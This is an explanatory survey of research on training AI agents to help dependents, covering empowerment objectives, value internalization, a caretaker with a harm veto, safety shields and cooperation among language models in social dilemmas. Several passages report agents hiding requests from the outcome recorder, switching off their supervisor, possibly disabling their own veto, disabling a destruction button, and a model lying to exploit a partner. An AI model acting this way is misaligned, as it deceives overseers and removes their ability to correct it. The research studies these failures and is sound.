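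In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues compare this kind of assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make decisions that matter instead of prescribing the best outcome. They replaced the maximum in the formula with the person's actual behaviour, which makes the quantity easier to learn from experience. In a cramped kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated human scored 91 with a helper trained this way, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with one that used Du and colleagues' method. A drawback of the change is that someone who always takes the same action in a given situation has no empowerment there by this measure.

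Some of the same researchers applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). They reason that a programmer who types predictable text has little influence over how the program turns out. An assistant can write that text without taking a decision away, and should stop where a real decision begins. For each training example, they cut a program short and found the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a probability above a cut-off. If the next four tokens, or word fragments, have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, the probability of the whole continuation falls to 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and then 0.55 as each token is added. With a cut-off of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and stop.

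In a test on 554 competition problems, another language model stood in for the programmer. It solved more than twice as many problems with one small assistant trained this way as with the strongest alternative. Eighteen people then tried a similar assistant with a looser cut-off and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, 20 tokens at most |
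|---|---|---|
| Participants who preferred it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. They preferred the one that wrote less of their program. However, Ellis and colleagues didn't calculate which futures a programmer could reach. They used the predictability of the text, which gives only an upper limit on empowerment. None of the assistants they compared with the trained one stopped when unsure, so the gain may come from stopping when unsure, regardless of the theory of empowerment.

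Developers usually train chatbots with a preference model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that this may not reliably stop a chatbot from disempowering its users if their ratings reflect momentary satisfaction, and proposes that the preference model also reward empowerment. A chatbot might earn that reward just by adding a phrase such as "but you know best", since the automated grader in that research sometimes rated otherwise identical advice differently because one version included such a phrase.

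The copilot and the coding assistant helped real people, but their designers trained them to do so from the start. Neither result shows that an agent trained to help simulated dependents would also help humans.

### When more choice is not better

Empowerment counts every distinguishable state equally. A dependent that can reach any of eight identical piles of berries has 3 bits of empowerment, while one that can reach either berries or water has 1 bit and is probably better off. Some of the things people value most reduce their options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday, and say an assistant should not obstruct the decision to have a child.

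How far ahead the caretaker looks determines whether it protects the dependent. The dependent in the den starves after twenty ticks without a berry. A dead dependent is in the same state whatever it did before, so its empowerment is zero. A caretaker that looks thirty ticks ahead has a reason to feed the dependent, but one that looks two ticks ahead has none until it is almost dead.

Danger can even raise the dependent's empowerment. If the field has a hole within the dependent's reach, ending up at the bottom counts as a fifth possible ending, and empowerment with the door open rises from 2 bits to 2.3. The formula takes the maximum over everything the dependent could do, so the dependent's likelihood of falling in doesn't affect the result. A caretaker that adds up empowerment over a whole run would lose reward after a fall, but it would keep the door shut only if it expected the dependent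 to be likely to fall in.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure that accounts for a person's goals and mistakes. For each goal g the person might have, C(g) is the chance that they would actually attain it, with later success counting less. The person's power is log₂ of the sum of C(g)² over all goals. Two goals the person is certain to attain if they try give log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If each attempt has an even chance of success, the result is log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit.

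This measure falls when the list of options gets long. Suppose a person is 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With six options, they get what they want 60% of the time and have 1.1 bits of power. With twenty, they get it 28% of the time and have 0.6 bits, although plain empowerment would rise from 2.6 bits to 4.3.

Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with this objective to withhold the means of self-harm unless the person is very unlikely to use them that way. That would address the hole in the field, though it also gives the AI a reason to overprotect. In a simple model, they find that the AI will usually let people pause it but will disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently remove help that people rely on. All of this is theoretical, and they leave experiments to later work.

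Widening a dependent's choices can also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a helper, a user and a bystander in 400 random grids with movable boxes. In 27% to 56% of grids, depending on what the helper could do, helpers trained to maximise the user's empowerment left the bystander with less control than a randomly acting helper did. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the helper left it there because freeing it never benefited the user.

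Helpers that guessed the user's goal and could freeze the bystander still reduced the bystander's control in 96% of grids. Yang and colleagues then rewarded the helper for the empowerment of both the user and the bystander. They tested this in 106 grids where a helper that served only the user had reduced the bystander's control. The change raised the bystander's control in 52% of these grids, but the user earned significantly less reward.

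### The argument from embodiment

In all these designs, somebody decides whose choices the helper will widen. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that care for others could arise without such a decision. They start from a machine that will fail permanently unless it maintains itself, and whose sensors and rules for acting can be damaged by the world along with the rest of it. To last, the machine needs to keep many futures open, so it pursues its own empowerment over long periods. Other agents can increase or reduce the futures open to it, so it has a reason to understand those agents and protect the ones it relies on. Because the machine is part of the world it acts in, it has no fixed boundary between itself and everything else, and it may come to treat agents that coordinate reliably with it as part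 of itself.

The first part of this argument has some experimental support. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment, and the agents gathered resources, survived and built a house in the game Crafter. The step from empowering oneself to caring for others remains theoretical. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats egoism and altruism as separate policies. An egoistic agent chooses the action that most empowers itself, while an altruistic agent chooses the action that most empowers another agent, and the designer has to specify which one.

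Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiment, but cite the pet result as support, saying that the agent freed the pet "without any explicit other-regarding objective". However, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had included the pet's location in the agent's state, and the agent no longer favoured an open fence when β was zero. The other result Christov-Moore and colleagues cite is homeostatic coupling, where Yoshida and Man added the dependent's drive to the reward by hand. In both cases the designers built in the link to the other agent, but the argument requires that link to come from vulnerability.

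The argument also relies on others being useful to the machine. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that taking options away from others often backfires in the long run, because it leaves everyone with fewer ways to recover when something goes wrong. That is plausible among partners who need one another, but like reciprocity, it does not cover a dependent that can give nothing back. Nor does it cover people who might want to switch the machine off, since they are not reliable partners either. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that a machine with a drive to persist might resist shutdown, but reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might be easier to correct. A direct test would place such a machine beside a dependent it doesn't need, leave the dependent out of its reward, and see whether it helps.

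## Whether care lasts after its reward stops

No experiment so far has removed the reward that taught an agent to help and then let the agent keep learning. The second of the four steps from simulated dependents to people is for care to last through that change. An ordinary learning agent's care does not. Researchers have tried giving the agent an internal copy of the missing reward and blocking harmful actions however much reward they would bring.

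### How rewarded help disappears

In the berry field, neglect brings more reward than care once the reward for the dependent's survival ends. If training continues, the caretaker learns this gradually. Occasionally it skips a delivery by chance and stores five more berries in the ten ticks it saves. Each rewarded skip makes another more likely, so deliveries become rarer until they stop. A caretaker with a long history of helping almost never skips a delivery, so it has few chances to learn that skipping brings more reward. Its deliveries still decline, but more slowly.

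Extinction is the fading of a behaviour after its reward stops. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes evidence against the prediction of classical learning theories that extinction erases what an animal has learned. The old response can come back after a pause, or when the animal returns to the place where it learned it. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, extinction suppresses the response in a particular setting and leaves the original learning intact. Animals therefore retain more than a simple reward-learner would, but a dependent that needs feeding now gets no help while the habit is suppressed.

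Rewards can even weaken small children's existing inclination to help. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* cites an experiment in which 20-month-olds helped less after being rewarded for helping, and suggests that such rewards lead children to attribute their helpfulness to the reward. According to *Why help others?*, material rewards had this effect but praise did not. An untrained network starts with no inclination to help, so its designer has to find some other way to make the help last.

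### An internal copy of the reward

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, started from the fact that children keep doing what their parents taught them when the parents are out of the room. They first reproduced the problem of learned behavior stopping when its reward stops, using a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. A caregiver gave the agent 0.4 points for reaching a green square, and each step forward took away 0.045. A four-step route gained about 0.22 points while the caregiver was present but lost 0.18 after the caregiver left. Standing still lost nothing. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, and an ordinary agent's performance quickly fell to zero.

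Their remedy is a second neural network, the internal social reward model. While the caregiver is present, this network learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the current state and the agent's action. Once the caregiver leaves, the prediction replaces the real thing. The agent's reward on each step is

R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i,

where R_e comes from the environment, R_s from the caregiver and R_i from the internal model, and P is 1 if the caregiver is present and 0 if not. Agents with the internal model kept reaching the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

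*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) describes a similar, earlier design. Its agents learned to predict what their group would disapprove of and earned an internal reward for disapproving of the same things. This teaches an agent to enforce the group's opinion, which may or may not protect anyone's welfare.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then changed the task to helping another agent reach the green square. A boulder blocked that agent's only route. The learner could move the boulder, but the caregiver rewarded it only when the other agent arrived. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, learners without the internal model soon stopped helping, while learners with it kept clearing the path in grids they had not seen before.

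Those grids were new, but the same program had generated them, and the other agent always needed the same thing. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested a harder change of layout only in the version without a second agent. Agents that had trained with one obstacle trained for another 6,000 episodes with five obstacles and only internal reward. They ended up significantly better than copies that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and about as good as agents that still received the caregiver's reward. The reward model only has to detect arrival, while the policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right, so the reward model can remain accurate in a new layout where the old policy fails, and the agent can then relearn the route by itself.

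If the internal model is inaccurate, further learning makes the agent's behavior worse. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained one version of the agent on a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward kept rising while it reached the goal less and less often. In one example, it kept repeating a loop that the model wrongly scored as rewarding. Each doubling of the number of caregiver rewards cut the model's squared error roughly tenfold, but an agent that continues to learn keeps seeking whatever the model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. The caregiver also has to reward the right thing. A caregiver that gave points for moving the boulder would teach the learner to move boulders even when nobody needed to get past.

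In this design the agent still gets a reward, which now comes from within. People may work in a similar way, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare the internal reward to the warm glow of helping. But other rewards can outweigh a warm glow. In the boulder grids, only helping earned the learner points. If clearing a path took ten steps and another job earned it 0.05 points a step, the learner would get 0.5 points from the job and about 0.4 from helping, so it would learn to leave the boulder where it was.

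### A caretaker in the water world

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tries to build an AI whose care no other reward can outweigh. In Hinton's proposal the AI is the mother, but Balogh argues that it first has to be a child. In Balogh's design, a "mother" network supervises the caretaker AI's training and is then removed. The caretaker's dependents are simulated people who sometimes need water.

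A request for water arrives with probability 0.5 per step, and the caretaker has two steps to serve it. The caretaker can give someone water, replace the water, or do its own task, which earns r points. A faster version of the task earns r + 1 but uses up the time left for the request. Giving clean water to the person who asked earns 3 points of thanks. The water is sometimes poisoned. If it is and two steps are left, the caretaker can help safely only by replacing the water now and serving the clean water on the next step. If it does its own task first, it will have to poison the person or miss the deadline.

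Balogh separates the actions the caretaker may take from the reward it would get for them. It grades whatever happens to a person on a fixed scale that neither the mother nor the caretaker can change: 1 for relief or no harm, 0.2 for a missed deadline (a lapse) and 0 for poisoning. A learned measure of acceptability then scores each action by the worst grade that may follow if the caretaker chooses well from then on. If the caretaker does its own task when the water is poisoned and two steps are left, it harms nobody immediately, but the action scores 0.2 because a lapse is the best outcome still available. A separate policy learns from the caretaker's own reward. When the caretaker acts, a veto removes every action that scores below 0.5, and the policy picks from the rest. If no action reaches 0.5, the veto leaves only the highest-scoring ones.

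During training, the mother checks each action the caretaker proposes. If the action is harmful, the mother carries out the right one and ends the caretaker's run, so the caretaker earns no further reward. If the mother only corrected the action, the caretaker would learn to make the mistake, because it would always do better by keeping its own reward and also collecting the thanks for the mother's service.

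The measure also has to work for people who did not appear in training. In early trials, caretakers that had learned the names Anna and Béla failed with a newcomer, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. Balogh therefore gives the measure only a description of the action's role. The roles are few enough to count, and each specifies whether someone is waiting, how much time is left, whether the water is clean, and what the action does.

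- With nobody waiting there are four kinds of action (giving water, the task, the fast task and replacing the water). Each can happen with clean or poisoned water, which makes 8 roles.
- With someone waiting, giving water to that person differs from giving it to somebody else, so there are five kinds of action. They apply with two steps left and either kind of water, and with one step left and clean water, which makes 15.
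- With one step left and poisoned water, giving it to anyone is simply poisoning, which leaves 4.

The measure is therefore a table of 27 scores that stays the same however many people there are. Balogh trained it with two people and checked it in worlds with up to 128. The veto let no unsafe action through across 144,646 combinations of situation and action. This is relevant to the third step, help for unfamiliar dependents, but Balogh built into the network's input the assumption that a stranger's thirst matters as much as Anna's, so the network did not have to learn it.

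### The indifference theorem

The vocabulary of harm has to come from outside the learner because of what Balogh calls the indifference of the careless learner. If two worlds have the same rules, observations and rewards, and differ only in which outcomes count as harm, a learner that starts from the same network in each and uses only its own reward will change in the same way in both. The proof is that the harm labels appear nowhere in the learner's calculations, so changing them cannot affect the result. Balogh checked this by inverting every label in the water world, and the learner's policy followed an identical path. In another test, caretakers without a measure let requests lapse at a rate of 0.354 per step, even though they could observe that someone was thirsty.

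The theorem allows for help that happens to be rewarded. The caretaker can learn to serve water in order to be thanked, but only until something else brings more reward. Balogh also notes that a language model's knowledge about care can still be relevant. The theorem shows that at least one source of training has to depend on what happens to the recipient. Yoshida and Man's coupled reward is such a source, and so is the caregiver in the boulder grids.

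### Penalty, gate and veto

The usual way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward. If a caretaker gets 3 points of thanks for serving a request, or r points minus a penalty of c for ignoring it and doing its own task, it scores higher by ignoring the request once r is above 3 + c. Balogh checked penalties up to 1,000, and even the 1,000-point penalty failed when the caretaker's own task was worth more than 1,003 points.

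A multiplicative gate is a number g between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole value of a harmful action, including the rewards expected later. Whether it prevents the action depends on how the competing reward arrives. Suppose the caretaker's own task gives a very large reward r on every step, and each later step counts 0.95 times as much as the one before. A caretaker that always serves requests can expect a total of about 15.3r from a step with nobody waiting. When a request has one step left, serving it gives up this step's reward and leaves 0.95 × 15.3r, or about 14.5r. Ignoring it gives r now plus the same 14.5r later, and the gate reduces that total to g × 15.5r. Ignoring the request therefore has the higher value if g is above 14.5/15.5, or about 0.936.

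A stricter gate still works against higher rewards of this kind, because a caretaker that serves the request will collect the higher reward on later steps anyway. But a single large bonus for the harmful action can outweigh any gate, because even after the bonus is multiplied by 0.01, a larger bonus still gives a larger reward. The table gives Balogh's thresholds, with the ordinary task worth 1 point in the rows for the gate.

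| Protection | Effect on the value of a harmful action | When harm becomes the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 | Subtracts 100 | The caretaker's own task pays more than 103 |
| Gate of 0.5 | Halves it | A one-off bonus exceeds 36 |
| Gate of 0.01 | Divides it by 100 | A one-off bonus exceeds 3,391 |
| Veto | Removes the action | Never, if the scores are right and a safe action exists |

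Research on shielding, in which a program blocks an agent's unsafe actions, also suggests that penalties alone don't reliably keep agents safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that lost a point whenever it slipped into lava learned to reach its goal fairly well but kept slipping in throughout training. Shielded agents slipped in only a few times. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that larger penalties made agents safer but did not guarantee safety.

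Balogh proves that if permitted actions keep their ordinary values, and those values can be of any size, only a veto guarantees that the caretaker never picks a forbidden action. If every value before the penalty lies between −M and M, a penalty greater than 2M is enough, because it brings even the best forbidden action below −M, the lowest value a permitted action can have. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted rewards in a run add up to at most twenty times the largest single reward, so a designer who caps the rewards could get the same protection from a large penalty. The veto is for cases where nobody can say in advance how much a forbidden action might be worth.

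### Learning after the mother leaves

The veto depends on the scores, which later learning might change. Balogh first protects the scores by preventing the caretaker's own reward from updating them. In the main test, the caretaker trained with two people until every score was within 0.1 of its correct value, close enough that a lapse (0.2) always scored higher than poisoning (0). The mother then left, and the caretaker entered a world with four people. Balogh raised the reward for the caretaker's own task from 2 to 60 while the policy kept learning. In five runs, the veto blocked every action it should have. Harm stayed at 0.0118 per step, which was unavoidable because the caretaker sometimes started with poisoned water and only one step left.

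Balogh next let a second teacher, which labelled everything harmless, influence the scores. If this teacher has weight f, the score for a lapse moves toward 0.2 × (1 − f) + f, which reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. With a weight of 0.25, the score drifted from 0.2 to 0.4 and no decision changed. With a weight of 0.4, the veto began to allow lapses after 27 updates. Harm came later, once the policy had found the newly permitted actions, so a developer who watched only for harm would have noticed the problem too late.

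Protecting old judgements is harder in most neural networks than in a table of 27 separate scores, because the same hidden units serve many purposes and learning a new task can disturb an old judgement. Balogh handles this with a rule for accepting updates. The network computes a care readout, a weighted sum of its hidden activations, and allows an action if the sum is zero or more. After each proposed update, the program searches for a readout that still gives the right answer on a complete list of protected examples. The sum must clear zero by a fixed margin m, and the overall size of the weights must not exceed a bound B. If the program finds such a readout, it accepts the update and the new readout. Otherwise it halves the update and tries again, and if no size works it keeps the old network.

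The bound matters because a network can still separate harmless from harmful actions after the gap between them has become too small to be reliable. Suppose one hidden unit has an activation of 0.1 for a harmless action and −0.1 for a harmful one. With a margin of 0.5, the readout needs a weight of 5. If learning moves the activations to 0.02 and −0.02, it needs a weight of 25, and a small disturbance in the activations could then reverse the judgement. With a bound of 10, the rule would reject that update. Balogh proves that an acceptable readout exists exactly when B × ρ is at least m, where B is the bound, m is the margin, and ρ measures how far apart the network keeps the two groups of examples. Here ρ is 0.1 before the update and 0.02 after it.

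To stress-test the rule, Balogh added a second small world in which the caretaker drafts a reply to someone and then says it or replaces it. One word is harmful to say but not to draft. Further training pushed the network to represent harmful and harmless speech similarly while it learned an unrelated task. Three networks went through 120 proposed updates each. With the rule, the networks kept every judgement, and their error on the unrelated task still fell by more than three quarters. In one run the rule rejected 72 updates outright. Without the rule, two networks came to block every available action in some situations, and the third allowed harmful speech in 18 situations.

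Balogh then ran the three protected networks from every starting situation with a request waiting, in both worlds, with two, three and four people and with the caretaker's own task worth 60 points. None of the 486 episodes lasted more than two actions, and none involved avoidable harm. In the 270 speech-world episodes, the caretaker always replied without the harmful word. In 54 of the water episodes some harm was unavoidable, and the caretaker chose a lapse over poisoning.

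These checks are exhaustive but cover only two tiny worlds, so they provide little evidence about more varied behaviour. A conventional program that computed the safe actions from an exact model of the world made the same choices as Balogh's networks in all 486 episodes. The networks no longer needed the model when they acted, but it had supplied all 48 judgements that the rule protected. Balogh's contribution is to show that the learned judgements matched the program's and survived training designed to destroy them.

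The measure had to look ahead. An earlier version that learned only the immediate grades failed Balogh's preregistered test. Two of the pass criteria were badly chosen, and one of them set a limit on harm that was below the unavoidable amount. But one run in five also did a great deal of avoidable harm. In that run, the caretaker kept working on its own task while the water was poisoned, even though there was still time to replace the water.

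### Where the 27 roles fail

Balogh also built two slightly more complex worlds, one with two people and one with four, in which the old table gives wrong answers. In the two-person world, both people can be thirsty at once. With clean water and two steps left, the caretaker can safely do its own task first if one person is waiting, but not if two are, because the one remaining step is not enough to serve both. The old description includes only one request, so both cases have the same role and get the same score. As a result, the table allows eight harmful actions in the two-person world and 96 in the four-person world.

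In the second world, the water can run out. Giving a dose to the wrong person is harmless if there are two doses, but leaves the thirsty person with nothing if there is only one. The role does not include the number of doses left. Adding the missing distinctions brings the number of roles to 31 or 32 in the first world and 36 or 37 in the second.

These are small extensions, and each needed a new description and a new round of checks. A caretaker for people would face needs that nobody had listed. It would also have to work out from what someone says that help is needed, who needs it and what each action would lead to. Balogh leaves this for later research and says it is an open question whether large models form such a description internally. Shields in general have this weakness. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that they often rely on a model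 of the world, a predefined set of safe states or an outside supervisor.

Language models also make it harder to control what shapes the care judgements. Balogh cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which one language model picked up another's traits by training on its outputs, even when those were only sequences of numbers. The effect appeared when the two models were closely matched. Training could therefore weaken the care even if a developer removed every text that argued against caring, because a text's topic does not reveal how training on it will change the model's weights.

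### Whether the caretaker would keep its care

Balogh asks whether a less capable mother can raise a more capable child, which is the case that matters for superintelligence. The experiments do not test this, because they increase the reward for the caretaker's own task. That makes neglect more tempting but does not give the caretaker a better understanding of the world than its mother had.

The closest test of a new ability let the caretaker hide a request from whoever records the outcome. Caretakers whose measure was trained on the reports hid requests on nearly every step. Actual harm rose to 0.264 per step, about 22 times the unavoidable level, while reported harm was zero. Harm stayed at the unavoidable level when the measure was trained on the person's actual condition, though that condition is easy to read in a simulation. Balogh accepts that a caretaker able to fake the relief itself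 would defeat a measure that relies on observation.

The guarantee also depends on the veto staying in place, and an agent behind a veto may never learn to do without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns against removing a shield suddenly, because agents come to rely on it too heavily, and suggests phasing it out. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned a game in which rival snakes try to cut each other off. When the researchers ran them without a shield, the agent trained without one did better than all those trained behind one, even when the shield had deducted 100 points for each action it blocked. Balogh saw something similar in the preregistered test, where three of five caretakers without a veto were still poisoning people after long training, although their measures scored poisoning correctly.

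Hinton expects that a caring system would not want to switch off its care. Balogh has no general result on that question, but the caretaker in that work would have a reason to do it. In the final comparison, its own return averaged 22.73 with the protected veto and 68.67 with no veto. Balogh did examine whether a caretaker would switch off its mother during training if it could. The caretaker does better by switching her off whenever the reward for helping is less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. When those rewards were 3 and 6, caretakers that lost their run after a mistake often switched the mother off. The measure did not prevent this because it protects the people who need water, not the supervisor.

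The measure would probably also allow the caretaker to disable its own veto. It scores an action by what could still go well afterwards if the caretaker chose well. A caretaker that removed its veto while nobody was waiting could still serve every later request, so the removal would score as harmless. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of the change and judges them by its present goals. To meet that condition, the measure would have to predict what the caretaker would actually do without the veto and count the resulting lapses against removing it.

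## What agents learn from social dilemmas and unfamiliar partners

Most experiments on helpfulness between learning agents involve no dependent. In these experiments, equal agents can help or harm each other, and researchers measure whether they learn to cooperate. Some experiments use language models, and some pair agents with partners they have never met, so the research is relevant to both the first step (learning to help) and the third (helping strangers). How relevant it is depends on whether the agents learn to care about others or only to trade favours.

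### How selfish learners end up worse off

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), with the agent's own payoff first.

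| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates with probability q, the agent earns 3q points on average by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1, by defecting. Defecting is always better, by q + 1 points. Two agents that start out choosing at random average 2.25 points each. Reinforcement learning makes the action with the higher average reward more probable, so both gradually come to defect, and their average falls to 1. An agent that switches to defecting gains one or two points and its partner loses three or four, but the partner's loss isn't part of the agent's reward.

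Sandholm and Crites saw small neural networks learn to defect in this way in 1996. Piche and colleagues found the same tendency in language models, even though these models have already absorbed human norms about fairness from their training text. The researchers had models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families play against themselves and trained them on their own payoffs. They called the two actions A and B so that the models could not simply recall what people write about the prisoner's dilemma. Every model began by earning more than mutual defection would bring, then drifted toward defection as training went on.

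The same thing happened in a game that requires conversation. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. The pair earns 100 points if the player with the winning hand takes everything, but only 55 if they split the coins evenly. Because the winning hand changes sides, both players do well over time if the winner takes everything. The trained models told each other their hands honestly, then asked for all the coins anyway.

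These results bear on the first step, and they weaken the hope that a language model's decent starting character will survive training in a world that rewards selfishness. The models started out fairly cooperative, and ordinary training on their own payoffs removed that cooperation.

### Counting the other player's reward

The most direct remedy is to change what the agents want. Peysakhovich and Lerer did this in 2018 by giving every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards. Other designers borrowed a finer scale from psychology, social value orientation, which describes how people trade their own gains against someone else's. In its simplest form, the agent's reward is

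cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × partner's payoff.

At an angle θ of 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it counts both payoffs equally, and at 90° it counts only its partner's. Dividing the reward by cos θ gives the coupled reward of Yoshida and Man, with w equal to tan θ. The kinship score of Rosseau and colleagues has the same place in the formula as w. With the payoffs above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if w is above 2/3, or θ is above about 34°.

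Hughes and colleagues (2018) used another idea from the study of human behaviour, inequity aversion, which is a dislike of unequal outcomes. For two players, the usual formula is

own payoff − α × (how far the agent is behind) − β × (how far it is ahead),

where each bracket counts as zero if the agent is not behind or not ahead. Here α measures something like envy and β something like guilt. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 5 − 5β instead of 5, so the agent prefers to cooperate once β is above 0.4. But cooperating with a defector earns −5α, while defecting earns 1, so two inequity-averse agents that both defect have no reason to stop. Which way they go depends on where they start. With β at 0.6 and α at 0, each learns to cooperate only if the other already does so more than half the time.

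Both remedies require somebody with the power to rewrite every agent's reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, looked for one that leaves the agents selfish. They let each agent hand over some of its reward along with its ordinary action. In a group of N agents, the gifts change an agent's payoff by

−(its own gift) + (the sum of the others' gifts) / (N − 1),

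so the total reward in the group stays the same.

Wang and colleagues concentrated on the Stag Hunt, a game about trust. Two players who hunt together earn 2 points each, and a player who forages earns 1 whatever the other does. A player who hunts alone gets r, which they set at −2, −6 or −10. Hunting earns more on average only if the other player hunts with a probability above (1 − r)/(2 − r), which is 75% when r is −2 and about 92% when r is −10. Agents that begin by choosing at random hunt much less often than that, so they usually learn to forage. Agents that could give gifts early in training ended up hunting together more often.

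The agents eventually stopped giving gifts. Wang and colleagues proved that in a game played once, an agent always earns more by keeping what it would have given, so no stable outcome includes a gift. This suits their purpose, because gifting changes how the agents learn and then disappears, leaving the original game unchanged. It is a problem for training a caretaker, because carrying a berry to a dependent is the same kind of gift.

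### Learning to reciprocate

Agents can also learn to cooperate without a change to their reward if they meet the same partner repeatedly. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A purely selfish agent should then cooperate, because cooperating throughout earns 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 14, and alternating between the two earns about 26.

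Ordinary learners seldom find this out for themselves, because they treat the partner as a fixed part of the world and miss that it responds to them. Foerster and colleagues solved the problem for small networks in 2018 with an algorithm that takes account of how the partner learns, and their agents discovered tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues adapted a later method of this kind, Advantage Alignment, to language models. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average. Ordinary training makes an action more or less probable according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

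A_self + β × γ × S × A_partner,

where S is the discounted total of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds and β is a constant (unrelated to the β for guilt).

The important part is S, which builds reciprocity into the formula. If the partner has treated the agent well, S is positive, and training favours actions that benefit the partner. If the partner has treated it badly, S is negative, and training favours actions that hurt the partner. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, and β × γ is 0.45, as in Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. The total is 1.7 when S is 3, which makes cooperation more likely, and −3.7 when S is −3, which makes it less likely.

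The training worked well among equals. The trained models played tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game where players divide hats, books and balls without talking, they earned about 86% of what full cooperation would, using a harsher strategy in which a single defection could lead to lasting defection. In a third game, Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with cooperators and almost always defected against defectors.

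Piche and colleagues also trained language models on the sum of both players' rewards, which is the same as a w of 1. These models earned the maximum possible reward when they played one another, but models trained on their own payoffs easily exploited them. Such exploitation is the usual argument for reciprocity over unconditional kindness, and it is a good argument when agents have conflicting goals.

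Their last experiment shows most clearly what a selfish learner picks up from its partner. They trained a small Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against a fixed GPT-5 nano. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to take advantage of GPT-5 nano, sometimes by lying about its hand, and GPT-5 nano went along with the resulting proposals. When they trained new models against fixed Advantage Alignment agents instead, the models learned to cooperate. The training method and reward were the same in both cases, but the partners differed, particularly in whether they responded to greed. The comparison is a little uneven, since the first half is a single run and the second uses only the six of eight Advantage Alignment agents that had learned to maximise the joint payoff. Still, it would be hard to describe the cooperative models as caring about their partners, since the same procedure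 produced a model that exploited a partner that didn't retaliate.

### Taking away the dependent's power to respond

GPT-5 nano could at least have asked for more coins, but a dependent can neither reciprocate nor retaliate. The caretaker's payoffs are the same as with a partner that always defects, so only the right-hand column of the prisoner's dilemma applies.

| | Caretaker's payoff | Dependent's payoff |
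|---|---|---|
| Caretaker helps | 0 | 5 |
| Caretaker neglects | 1 | 1 |

Repeating the game no longer makes a difference. If each round again counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, neglect earns the caretaker 10 in total and helping earns nothing.

A caretaker that has learned tit-for-tat does slightly better than a selfish one because it helps in the first round. But it receives nothing in return, so from then on it treats the dependent as a defector, even if the dependent is an infant. A harsher strategy, which defects permanently after one defection, gives the same result. Advantage Alignment would not help the dependent either, since S would then reflect only the caretaker's own choices and luck.

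The remedies that change the reward behave differently from one another here.

| What the caretaker has learned or been given | Cooperates with an equal that cooperates | Helps the dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish reward, single round | No | No |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | In the first round only |
| A weight w on the other's payoff | If w is above 2/3 | If w is above 1/4 |
| Inequity aversion | If β is above 0.4 | Never, with these payoffs |
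| Option of giving gifts | No, in a single round | No |

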